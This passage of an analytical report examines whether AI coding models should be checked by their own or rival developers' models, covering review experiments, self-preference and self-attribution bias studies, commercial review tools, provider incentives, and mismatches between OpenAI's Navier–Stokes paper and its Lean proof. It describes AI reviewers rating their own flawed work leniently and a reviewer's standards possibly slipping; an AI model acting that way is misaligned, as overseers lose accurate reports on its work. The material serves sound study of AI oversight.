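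Song scored each review with F1, a measure that rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms. The best rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 32.3%. Claude scored 28.6% when it reviewed the text in a fresh session, without access to the conversation that had produced it. Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The result gives no reason to pay extra for a single review by a rival, though it doesn't show that the two are equally good.

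Pairs of reviews gave a clearer result:

| Reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 of 150 (37.3%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Two by Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by each | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| Two by GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

A second Claude review added eight errors to the first one's 56, while a GPT-5.4 review added 29. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. But a single GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as two Claude reviews, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Because some sessions failed, Song could compare the mixed pair (one review from each model) with two GPT-5.4 reviews on only 145 errors. The mixed pair found 82 and the GPT-5.4 pair 76, a difference of 4.1 percentage points that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore cannot separate the value of a different model from the value of a more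 capable one. This is a serious limitation for a buyer, who might be able to get a more capable model from the same provider.

The headline figures in the table also use the best of Claude's three fresh-session runs, which found 56 errors, while the other two found 37 and 29. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. The worst mixed pair still did better than the best Claude pair, but by only 2 percentage points.

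Claude missed 94 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed about 54 of the same errors. They both missed 65, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. Adding a third review, by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the share of errors found by at least one model only from 56.7% to 58.0%. Some of the overlap in missed errors presumably comes from similar training, and some from errors that any reader would struggle to notice.

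According to the run logs, Claude planted the experiment's errors on purpose, in separate sessions, so they may have little to do with the mistakes it makes without noticing. The experiment shows how far two reviewers overlap, but it hardly tests whether a reviewer repeats the author's own mistakes, which is where a rival should have its largest advantage. Song also could not check the Claude reviews against raw output, and the program that counted hits may have missed some of Claude's, because 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English while the answer key was in Korean.

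The results behind the average also differed by kind of work. On the tutorials, all six arrangements with rival models scored above all four with Claude, and GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% against 24.5% for the fresh Claude review. On code, Claude scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 37.2%. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the errors in the code (40.0% compared with 36.7%), but more of its complaints were false alarms. Some of the rivals' false alarms arose because they did not know about tools or features specific to Claude, which they flagged as non-existent in 136 cases. Song did not test these differences for statistical significance, and the false alarms were sorted by keyword search, so these results are leads for further work more than findings.

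*A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) describes reviews of real code with no planted defects. From April to June 2026, one software team sent its code to two to four models at a time, and a person then reconciled the reviews into a list of 154 confirmed defects. Of these, 87 (56.5%) were each found by only one model. Each model found 47% to 64% of the confirmed defects in the code it reviewed, excluding one weak model that the team dropped.

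Stone reports that adding a second provider's models raised coverage from 33.6% to 57.1%. This exaggerates the benefit of the second provider. The 33.6% is the average share of all 154 defects that each of five providers found, and it counts defects as missed even when they were in code that the provider's models never saw. OpenAI's models, which reviewed all of the code, found 59% alone. The team also never ran the same model twice on the same code, so a second review by the first model might have found many of the 87 as well. A Claude model helped draft the list of defects, and other Claude models were among the reviewers.

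### Swapping authors and reviewers

Having two models each review their own work and the other's separates the benefit of a different reviewer from the benefit of a better one. If one model is simply the better reviewer, it will find more bugs in both sets. Caridad (2026), in *Models are worse at reviewing their own code*, ran this test for Greptile, a company that sells AI code review. He took 500 pull requests written with Anthropic's Claude Code and 500 written with OpenAI's Codex, and had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review all of them three times.

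Each model caught a larger share of the serious bugs in the other's code than in its own. The catch rates were 60.0% and 62.0% when the models reviewed each other's code and 53.7% and 50.5% when they reviewed their own, an average difference of about nine percentage points. Both models reviewed both sets of code, so a stronger reviewer or an easier set of bugs can't explain that difference. This is the best evidence here that a rival of similar ability finds more of a model's natural mistakes than the model itself does.

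Caridad suggests that models tend to miss the kinds of bugs they write. Missing behaviour made up 35.1% of the bugs in Claude's pull requests and 24.2% in Codex's, and GPT-5.5 was better than Opus at catching it (69.0% compared with 63.3%). His figures support the pattern, but the mix of bug types explains very little of the result. If each reviewer's catch rate depended only on the type of bug, the mix would give GPT-5.5 a lead of about half a point on Claude's code and Opus a lead of about 0.6 points on Codex's. Most of the nine points must come from differences within his eight categories, such as the assumptions a model makes both when it writes a function and when it reads it.

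Greptile has an interest in this result because it built a feature on it that sends Claude's code to GPT and GPT's code to Claude. The test also leaves out false alarms, which matter here because GPT-5.5 at first posted one or two comments per review and Opus posted seven or eight. GPT-5.5 had very low recall until Caridad told it to aim for seven to ten comments, so its final figures depend on how he prompted it. The answer key came from verified review comments, so it could only include bugs that someone had noticed. Caridad gives no margins of error.

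The test covers one review at a time, so it cannot show how much a mixed pair would beat two reviews by the better model. Song's experiment includes that comparison, but with planted errors and only one author.

### Why a model goes easy on its own work

A model might approve its own bad work because it favors that kind of work, recognizes the work as its own, or cannot detect the mistake. A different developer's model is the remedy only for the third problem. A provider could address the first two by changing how it asks for the review.

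Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answers first may be right. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to remove this problem by having models judge choices instead of prose. Ten models, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200. Every model then scored all 300 selections without being told which model had made them. The elements were worded the same for every model, so writing style could not reveal which one had made a selection, although each model did have recognisable tastes.

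Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. GPT-5.5 favoured its own by 0.86 points on a seven-point scale and Opus 4.7 by 0.51. But other judges also gave high scores to some of these selections. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, and left out two models that gave almost everything the same score, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. With those two included, it was 0.18. Self-preference also varied a good deal between judges, so an average near zero does not show that any particular model is impartial.

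*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that self-preference remained when models judged full written answers of about equal quality. The study compared how often each of 20 models picked its own answer with a baseline from comparisons that left its answers out. The more capable models were often at least as biased as the others. Having the judge compare the answers on separate criteria, instead of choosing an overall winner, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

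The two studies may both be right, because written answers carry a style that a model can recognise or find familiar, while Chae's story elements do not. But Yang and colleagues used two other AI models to decide which answers were of equal quality. Three experts who classified cases chosen for being close agreed with those models 79.8% of the time, so some of the apparent self-preference could reflect a real difference in quality. Neither study involved code or any other work with a right answer. A reviewer checking whether an edit applies the correct tax rate has less room for taste than a judge of stories, so self-preference is probably a smaller part of the shop's problem than these studies might suggest.

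Being told who made a selection can affect a judge's score even when the judge's taste does not. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges that a selection was "your own" or came from "another language model", and the label was false half the time. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as the judge's own, regardless of who had made it. Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another's. The labels had a smaller effect on the overall scores for research proposals.

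For code, the setting of the review seems to matter more than any label. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write repairs for real open-source programs and rate whether each repair was correct, then checked the ratings against the programs' tests. When the model saw the repair in a new conversation, its ratings separated good repairs from bad ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The score fell to 0.92 when the model was asked for a rating in the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the repair in a single reply. The scores fell mainly because models rated bad repairs too highly.

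When another model had written the repair, placing it in the reviewer's own conversation did not lower the score, which stayed at 0.99. The leniency therefore depends on the model having produced the work itself. In a related test on insecure code, telling the model that it was the author barely changed its ratings, which differs from what Chae's team found for stories. Perhaps labels affect ratings more when the model has little other evidence to judge by.

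A score of 0.99 is much better than the catch rates in the other experiments, which suggests that the good and bad repairs here were unusually easy to tell apart, so the fall in the score is more informative than its level. Khullar and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, point out that checking with a follow-up question in the same conversation saves money because the provider can reuse earlier computation. The cheaper way for a provider to check its own model's work is therefore also the more lenient one, which matters most when the provider charges a flat fee.

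Shared blind spots remain even when a provider hides the author's name and opens a new conversation. Song reports that Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models, largely on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models picking at random from the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Part of the difference arises because some wrong answers are tempting, and people fall for them too. The errors of larger and more accurate models were more alike, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on a rival's model as a checker.

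If this continues, a checker from another developer will add less as the leading models improve. Caridad guesses that the gap in his test would have been larger a year earlier, though he has no earlier test for comparison. But stronger models in Lu's study were better at checking the work of models from other families, so greater ability could offset some of the growing overlap. The newest models in any of these experiments are from the first half of 2026.

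### When a rival's check is worth its price

The shop should first start the review in a new conversation. This takes little effort and removes a source of leniency that switching to another developer's model would otherwise seem to fix. In Song's experiment, asking for a second look in the same conversation scored 21.7%, compared with 28.6% for a fresh review by the same model, and was the only arrangement that did significantly worse than the fresh review.

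A shop that pays for only one review should put the reviewer's ability ahead of which developer made it. Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 24.0% and 27.0% in the same experiment, no better than a fresh session with the author model. Between two reviewers of similar ability, Greptile's result favours the rival developer's model. If one edit in five contains a serious bug, a catch rate nine percentage points higher finds about 1.8 more bugs per 100 edits. If the rival's review also costs 50 cents more per edit, switching is worth the money when a missed bug does more than about $28 of harm. This estimate leaves out false alarms, and a rival without information about the author model's tools may raise more of them.

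The case for using a rival developer's model is stronger when a software company is already paying for a second review. In Song's experiment, a second review from GPT-5.4 found more than three times as many new errors as one from Claude. But the results for two GPT-5.4 reviews suggest that a company whose first reviewer is the strongest available may gain nearly as much from running it again as from adding a rival's model. A third model added so little that the money would probably be better spent on tests or an hour of a programmer's time.

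Some errors will get past all of these arrangements. If the tax rate changed after both developers had collected their training text, both models may treat last year's rate as correct and approve an edit that uses it. To catch the error, the shop needs a test that contains the official rate or an accountant who knows it.

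## What checking tools have providers built, and whose models do they use?

The online shop will probably use a review system from the company that sold it the coding model, or from GitHub, where it keeps its code, rather than build its own. The worked profit example suggests which checks providers would like to sell. A provider that charges by the token earns most when it runs the check itself, so the company whose model did the original work should build its own check. A competitor earns nothing from that work unless it checks it, so it should offer a rival check. A reseller, which sells access to models from several developers, earns money whichever model does the checking, so it should be willing to mix them. The products on sale mostly fit this pattern, though incentives are only one possible reason.

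### Checks by the model that wrote the code

Anthropic's main checking tool is Code Review, launched on 9 March 2026 for business customers. Anthropic uses the same system on nearly all its own pull requests, according to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). When a programmer opens a pull request, the tool starts several agents, which are copies of Claude that work without supervision. Each agent looks for a different class of problem, according to Anthropic's documentation. A verification step then checks every suspected bug against what the code does and discards the false alarms. The tool removes duplicates, ranks the remaining bugs by severity and posts each one beside the relevant line. For the shop's tax edit, one agent might flag that the new rate could also apply to old invoices, and the verification step would trace how the program handles dates before the shop saw any comment.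 A review takes about 20 minutes on average and doesn't approve or block the edit.

A review costs $15–25 on average. Anthropic bills it by the token, separately from the usage included in a customer's plan, so even customers with a flat subscription pay extra for each review. In the worked example, a provider charging a flat fee lost money on every check it ran. Anthropic avoids that loss by passing the cost to the customer. Customers can also choose to have a new review run each time a programmer uploads a revised version. At the average price, reviewing four uploads of a single edit would cost $60–100.

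After Anthropic started using Code Review, the share of its pull requests that got substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Anthropic says that its engineers' code output had grown by 200% in a year and that developers were stretched thin, so the baseline was hurried human review. Some of the comments may also be wrong. Anthropic reports that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect, but that figure leaves out any bad comments they ignored without marking. The tool found something in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50 lines.

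These numbers don't measure how many bugs the tool missed or whether another developer's model would have caught them. Anthropic still gives one persuasive example, in which Code Review flagged a one-line change that would have broken a working service's login system. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have noticed it.

Anthropic has since added other checks that use its own model. Ultrareview is a deeper review that a programmer starts manually, typically for $5 to $25 after three free runs. Anthropic promises that the tool "independently" reproduces every finding it reports, but it all runs on Anthropic's servers, so other Claude agents presumably do the reproducing. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company launched Claude Ship, another set of agents that review pull requests.

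Anthropic's Claude Code team is now trying to find the smallest amount of human review that does not increase incidents or reverts (changes the team has to undo), according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026). InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes the resulting process as several layers of automated checking, with human approval that depends on the risk of the change. Reverts and incidents are a better measure than comments because they count errors that did damage, but they still miss errors that nobody has discovered, such as a slightly wrong invoice.

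OpenAI also checks its model's work with the same model. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer that shares its underlying model with Codex and differs only in the task it gets. By October 2025 it handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. The team wanted it to post a comment only if the expected benefit was positive:

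*chance it is right × cost saved − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm*

Suppose a comment on the tax edit has an 80% chance of being right and would save the shop $50. Checking it takes $5 of a programmer's time, and a false alarm does $10 of harm because it teaches people to ignore the tool. The comment is then worth $33 on average. With the same odds and costs, a style comment that would save only $2 is worth −$5.40, so the tool should not post it. Trębacz and colleagues accepted that the tool would therefore miss some real bugs, reasoning that programmers bypass a reviewer that posts too many unhelpful comments.

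The team also looked for signs that the reviewer went easy on Codex. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to code changes, compared with 53% of comments on human-written requests. The team judged the reviewer similarly effective on both. But in another test, it found fewer of the known bugs in Codex's code than in human code, and the difference grew when it had less computing power for each review. Shared errors would produce this result, but so would Codex's bugs being harder to find. The test also included only bugs that someone had already identified. The team did not report running another developer's reviewer on the same code, which could have helped to separate the two explanations.

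### OpenAI's reviewer inside Claude Code

Three weeks after Anthropic launched Code Review, OpenAI released a plugin that runs Codex inside Claude Code. Daniel Vaughan's *codex-plugin-cc* (2026) dates the release to 30 March and calls it unprecedented for a company in this market to ship an official add-on for a competitor's product. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a Codex plugin that runs inside Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that a programmer can ask Codex for a standard review or an "adversarial" one that challenges the design, or hand Codex the whole task. An optional "review gate" prevents Claude Code from finishing a change until Codex has reviewed it.

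If the shop used the plugin, Claude would write the tax edit, Codex would raise an objection, and Claude would revise the edit. The shop would pay Anthropic for the revision, and that payment is the small gain from a rival's check in the worked example. OpenAI would do the checking but would not always be paid for it, because the plugin works with a free ChatGPT account as well as with a paid subscription or metered access.

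Giving reviews away makes sense if they lead to larger sales. The Decoder calls the plugin a Trojan horse that gets Claude Code's users accustomed to Codex. In the worked example a check earns $2 and a task earns $5, so OpenAI could afford to lose money on many checks if a few customers then moved their coding to Codex. The function for handing over tasks makes that move easy. OpenAI may also gain when Claude's code looks bad, so unlike a provider that checks its own work, it is tempted to exaggerate faults and has less reason to suppress false alarms. There is no evidence that Codex exaggerates faults in Claude's code, but a rival is not necessarily impartial.

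### Resellers that pair models

In April 2026, GitHub (2026) added a reviewer called Rubber Duck to the command-line version of Copilot. At first, a GPT model reviewed the work of Claude models. GitHub later also had Claude review GPT's work.

According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the model doing the work pauses at certain points, such as after drafting a plan or writing tests, and sends what it has to the critic. The critic can read the whole program but cannot edit it. It returns a list of problems sorted by severity. The first model decides what to do about them and gives the user a summary of the critique instead of the full text. Users can ask for a critique at any time, but otherwise the first model controls when the critic looks at the work. In the National Research Council's terms, Rubber Duck has some technical independence and very little managerial independence.

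GitHub tested Rubber Duck on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult repairs to real programs. It compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 alone, and Sonnet with GPT-5.4 as its critic. The pair closed 74.7% of the gap between the two Claude models. How much this improves on Sonnet alone depends on the size of the gap. If Sonnet solved 50 of 100 problems and Opus solved 54, for example, the pair would solve about 53. On problems that involved at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, GitHub reports that the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone.

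GitHub did not report a result for Sonnet with a second Claude session as its critic, so the test doesn't show whether the benefit came from using another developer's model or from having any second review. GPT-5.4 may be better at programming than Sonnet, in which case a stronger Claude critic might have done as well. GitHub also did not say how much the pair cost to run compared with Opus.

GitHub has since run a better test, using its Copilot code review tool. Help Net Security reports that Copilot now gives the same change to several reviewers, which work separately before it combines their findings. On 219 proposed changes to open-source programs, with a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model arrangement. Both sides spent the same amount, and the single model could use its budget on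 repeated reviews, so this comparison comes much closer to isolating the value of mixing developers. The gain of 4.9 percentage points is also close to the 4.1 points in Song's experiment, where the difference could have been due to chance. However, GitHub sells these reviews, and the comparison doesn't include false alarms.

The way a tool combines reviews can waste some of this gain. Copilot's Lite level uses four reviewers and publishes a finding only if enough of them report it. Voting removes false alarms, but it can also remove a real bug that only one reviewer noticed, which is the kind of bug a buyer would want a different model to catch. In the reviews Stone collected, more than half of the confirmed defects were found by only one model. The Balanced and Max levels have an additional reviewer check the findings. That costs more, but the tool can keep a finding that only one reviewer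 reported if the evidence supports it. Max uses eight reviewers drawn from three models.

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, applies the same idea to written reports. Its Researcher tool gathers information from the web and a company's own documents. Microsoft says that with an option called Critique, GPT writes a draft and Claude reviews it. Claude checks whether the sources are reliable, the report answers the whole request and each important claim has a citation, then produces an improved version. With another option, Council, GPT and Claude each write a complete report, and Microsoft adds a summary of where they agree and disagree.

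Council leaves more of the checking to the reader but lets them see where the models disagree. If the shop asked which tax rate applies to a foreign sale and the two reports gave different rates, it would know to call an accountant. Critique might fix the error without the shop learning that the models had disagreed.

*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, reports that Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity's Deep Research on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks in ten fields. Deep Research, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was the best system in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The improvement was 13.88%, which implies scores of about 57 for Critique and 50 for Deep Research. But the two products differ in their search tools, instructions and models, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much reviewing helps.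 Microsoft's comparison of Researcher with Critique and Researcher with a single model is more useful. Scores were higher with Critique by 3.33 points for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy.

As with Rubber Duck, the test did not compare the reviewer with a second pass by the model that wrote the draft. An AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, graded the reports. Because the reviewer rewrites the report, some of the gain comes from better writing and extra material. The accuracy score matters most to a buyer who wants errors removed, and it improved the least of the three scores.

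Critique also fits poorly with the earlier account of flat fees. Customers pay for Researcher per user per month, as a commenter on Microsoft's post pointed out, so a second model adds to Microsoft's costs without adding to its revenue. Yet Microsoft made Critique the default when customers let Researcher choose the model, presumably because it expects better reports to win or keep customers. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026), Constellation Research interprets the move as a way to depend less on OpenAI and to compete on how well Microsoft combines models with a customer's own information. The firm expects Amazon and Google, whose cloud services also offer several developers' models, to do something similar.

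### Who reviews whom on GitHub

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's count of 248,641 AI-written pull requests with an AI review gives some idea of how people use such tools. The share that the same product reviewed varies enormously:

| Product that wrote the code | Requests with an AI review | Reviewed by the same product |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 173,957 | 95.7% |
| Amazon Q | 583 | 91.8% |
| Devin | 4,982 | 76.5% |
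| OpenAI Codex | 68,848 | 54.1% |
| Claude Code | 2,052 | 0.5% |
| Cursor | 2,309 | 0% |
| Google Jules | 478 | 0% |

(A request that got both kinds of review counts twice.)

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb used signatures to identify which product had written or reviewed a request. Claude Code, for example, can add a line naming Claude as a co-author, and CodeRabbit posts from an account that only CodeRabbit controls. They did not accept the name of a branch (a programmer's working copy for preparing a change) as evidence, because anyone can start a branch name with "codex/". This rule excluded 38% of 4.6 million candidate requests. False matches should therefore be rare, but the study misses work whose author removed the signature. It misses fewer reviewers than authors because the main review tools post from their own accounts.

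The 0.5% for Claude Code is almost no guide to Anthropic's current products, because the data run from January 2024 to 15 April 2026 and Code Review existed for only the last five weeks of that period. It was then a preview for business customers, who probably keep most of their code private, and the study covers only public projects. Anthropic already offered a lighter tool that could review pull requests, but few public projects seem to have used it in a way that left a signature. Among other companies' tools, Copilot reviewed 956 of Claude Code's pull requests during the period studied, CodeRabbit 716 and Google's Gemini Code Assist 501. A new count would probably show Claude reviewing more of its own code.

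Copilot's 95.7% can also mislead, because the study sorts cases by product rather than by model. An edit that Claude wrote and GPT reviewed, both through Copilot, would count as same-product. Copilot accounts for 80% of all same-product reviews, and among requests that other products wrote, same-product reviews make up only about half. The zero for Google Jules may understate how often Google reviews its own product's code, because Jules writes code but does not review it, while Google's separate Gemini Code Assist does. If the 117 cases that paired two products of one company were all Jules with Gemini Code Assist, Google would have reviewed about a quarter of Jules's requests.

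### Companies that mainly sell reviews

Several companies that sell code review argue that a provider should not check its own work. They would gain customers if buyers agreed, so their claims call for the same caution as a provider's claims about its own tool.

Xu and Ye (2026) make the argument for CodeRabbit in *The more AI writes the code, the more review needs independence*. They wrote it the day after SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor. Cursor sells both a code editor with its own coding agents and a reviewer called Bugbot. According to Xu and Ye, Bugbot's default model was Composer 2.5, from the same family that writes Cursor's code. CodeRabbit uses a mixture of models, but Xu and Ye do not name them, so a buyer cannot tell whether Claude reviews Claude's work.

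They also cite SOC 2, a set of controls that many business customers expect their suppliers to follow, which says the author of a change should not also approve it. The rule is sensible, but it covers approval, and Anthropic's Code Review only comments. A company whose own programmer approves each change would therefore seem to satisfy the rule even if Claude had written and reviewed the code.

Vazquez-Elsayed makes a subtler argument on behalf of Tenki, another review company, in *Your AI Coding Agent and Code Reviewer Shouldn't Be the Same Company*. In December 2025, Cursor agreed to buy Graphite, which has its own AI reviewer. If that reviewer found many bugs in code from Cursor's agent, customers might conclude that the agent was poor. The reviewer's standards could fall without anyone ordering it, because the company could raise the threshold for a warning a little at a time, and each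 step would look like a reasonable way to reduce annoyance.

This is plausible, but Tenki's evidence for it is poor. In Tenki's own test with 122 planted bugs, its reviewer caught 84, Cursor's caught 39 and Graphite's caught 4. Vazquez-Elsayed gives no false alarm rates and does not claim that independence alone explains the gap. Independence cannot explain much of the gap, since Cursor's reviewer caught almost ten times as many bugs as Graphite's even though both belong to the same company.

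Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data provide a weak test of whether products review their own work leniently. A lenient reviewer would presumably comment less, but Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on other products'. Devin and Amazon Q also commented more on their own, while Codex commented about equally on both. However, the pull requests may have differed in size and difficulty, and a few with very many comments produced most of the difference.

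Price is the other selling point. Sood's *Anthropic Claude Code Review* contrasts Anthropic's $15–25 per review with the unlimited reviews that her own company, CodeAnt AI, sells for $24 per user a month. At Anthropic's price, reviewing 20 pull requests a month from one programmer would cost $300–500. CodeAnt cannot spend close to that on computing for $24, so the two companies are probably selling very different amounts of checking. A flat fee also gives a provider an incentive to skimp on checks, even if it is independent of the model developers.

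### How well incentives explain the pattern

| Product | Seller | Who does the work | Whose model checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Review, Ultrareview | Anthropic | Claude or anyone else | Claude |
| Codex code review | OpenAI | Codex or anyone else | The model behind Codex |
| Codex plugin | OpenAI | Claude | The model behind Codex |
| Rubber Duck | GitHub | Claude or GPT | The other of the two |
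| Critique | Microsoft | GPT | Claude |
| Bugbot | Cursor | Cursor's agents or anyone else | Cursor's Composer by default |

OpenAI appears on both sides of this table, with an own check for its customers and a rival check for Anthropic's. Anthropic's Code Review can also be either, because it examines any pull request in a project where the customer has turned it on. If a customer switched its coding work to Codex and kept Code Review, it would become a rival check. Google's Gemini Code Assist reviewed 8,995 pull requests from Codex, so providers are willing to check their competitors' work. But none of the tools from Anthropic or OpenAI uses a competitor's model to check the work of the provider's own model, and this is the part of the predicted pattern that holds up best.

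Cursor has a provider's incentives as well as a reseller's, because a company keeps more of the price when customers use its own model. That could explain why Cursor reviews code with its own model by default, even though it also resells other developers' models.

Ordinary costs could produce the same pattern, whatever providers think about independence. Anthropic can run Claude at cost, but it would have to buy GPT from OpenAI. In the worked example, a provider would make nothing on a check bought from a rival at the full $4 price. GitHub and Microsoft already have contracts with both developers and software that connects to both sets of models, so adding a check by a second developer's model costs them relatively little.

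A cross-provider check also sends the customer's material to another company. The customer's administrator has to allow Anthropic's models in Microsoft's settings before anyone can use Critique. Even a provider's own check can conflict with a data agreement. Anthropic does not offer Code Review to organisations that have arranged for the company to retain none of their data. A provider that added a competitor's model would need a second set of permissions from every cautious customer.

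Defaults probably explain much of what customers use. Copilot is built into the site that hosts the pull requests, so customers may have it review its own work more for convenience than because of any judgement about quality. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb warn that their results may reflect how products connect to each other and what triggers a review. But defaults cannot explain why Anthropic and OpenAI built the tools they did.

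OpenAI's plugin helps to distinguish incentives from cost and data problems as reasons for a provider not to offer a rival's model as a reviewer. It uses the programmer's own Codex installation and OpenAI account, so Anthropic doesn't buy GPT tokens or send code to OpenAI itself. Anthropic could build a similar connection into Code Review and let customers add a second reviewer at their own expense, but Code Review runs all its agents on Anthropic's servers. That is only weak evidence that Anthropic wants to keep the business for itself, because customers may not have asked for anything else, and those who want Codex's opinion can already install the plugin. GitHub's latest test gives customers a reason to ask for such a connection. If Anthropic or OpenAI then refused one that cost it little and raised no new data problem, there would be a much stronger case that incentives were the reason.

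## What happens when a provider publishes results that outsiders struggle to check?

Between September and November 2026, OpenAI announced hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model. Customers had not ordered this work and could not buy the model, so OpenAI earned nothing from tokens. It could earn a reputation for having the most capable model, but only if people believed the results. Unlike the online shop, mathematics has free software, the proof assistant Lean, that lets anyone check a finished formal proof without trusting the company that produced it.

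Mathematicians had reason to want such a check. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found solutions that other people had already published, as eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports, and the post has since disappeared. Lean could not have prevented this mistake, because the proofs GPT-5 found may all have been correct and Lean does not check whether a theorem has been proved before.

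### How Lean checks a proof, and what it leaves out

A Lean file contains definitions, a formal statement of the theorem and a proof. Lean checks that each step of the proof follows, by fixed logical rules, from the axioms, the definitions or theorems it has already checked, so the result does not depend on who wrote the proof or who runs the check. An author can still leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of an argument, or add an axiom that assumes the difficult part, so a reader should also confirm that the file contains neither.

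Lean does not check whether the formal statement is the one people wanted. A shop's billing program could be proved to put a tax rate on every invoice and still use last year's rate. Somebody who knows the subject has to read the statement and every definition it depends on.

Lean also doesn't check whether the formal proof matches the paper published with it. AI models now often translate written proofs into Lean, a process mathematicians call autoformalisation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example of how this can go wrong, using school algebra, in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They start with a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and a deliberately wrong proof of it. The proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and claims that both factors are nonnegative. But at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 and the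 factorisation equals −1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument as a Lean proof. The model used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result, so the Lean proof is valid but the written proof is still wrong.

The usual procedure makes it likely that the Lean proof will differ from the original argument. A model revises its Lean version until Lean accepts it, and no step compares the final version with the original. If the original argument is wrong, any version Lean accepts must be a different proof.

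### Two proofs of one theorem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, is whether a smooth flow can break down under these equations. On 8 September, OpenAI published a 166-page paper with its model's argument that it can, along with a Lean version. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to the Indian newspaper Mint.

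Mathematicians quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but could learn little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper "is not written for humans".

Anders Hansen's group at Cambridge then compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they do not match. Their first example concerns a step that solves an equation for an unknown function, given a known function *F*. The paper and the code both limit how sharply the solution can vary, but they need different information about *F*:

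*Paper: size of the solution up to m derivatives ≤ C × size of F up to m + 4 derivatives*

*Lean: size of the solution up to m derivatives ≤ K × size of F up to m + 5 derivatives*

Here *C* and *K* are constants that do not depend on *F*. Both arguments break *F* into waves and add up their contributions. Each bounded derivative of *F* makes the high-frequency contributions shrink by one more power of the frequency, and solving the equation removes one power. The paper uses bounds on four derivatives, which leaves three powers. This is enough because the sum is finite for any power above two. The Lean proof uses bounds on five derivatives, which leaves four powers, and its result is weaker because it requires the extra bound.

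The second example is an estimate involving pressure. The paper's bound depends on one measure of how much two flows differ, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, because the Lean proof uses a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues could not derive the paper's bound from the Lean one.

None of this shows the paper is wrong, and the group doesn't claim it is. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. That is plausible, and one valid proof is enough to answer the prize question. But OpenAI's repository described the code as a formalisation of the results in the paper, so a mathematician who uses the first estimate in other work would reasonably think Lean had checked it.

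OpenAI could probably have found these mismatches with little effort. When Hansen's group asked GPT-6 Astra about the two passages, it described each discrepancy in just over three minutes. The researchers had told it where to look and what worried them, so the test doesn't show that the model would find such problems unaided. They also describe the manual checking as very time-consuming. Still, a provider could run such a comparison on every lemma before publication and have a person check the ones it flags.

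The group also proves that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no program can solve in every case. This limits what a universal translator could achieve, but it has little bearing on how hard it is to compare one paper with one Lean file.

### The October release

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. According to Infobae, an Argentine news site, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledged that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

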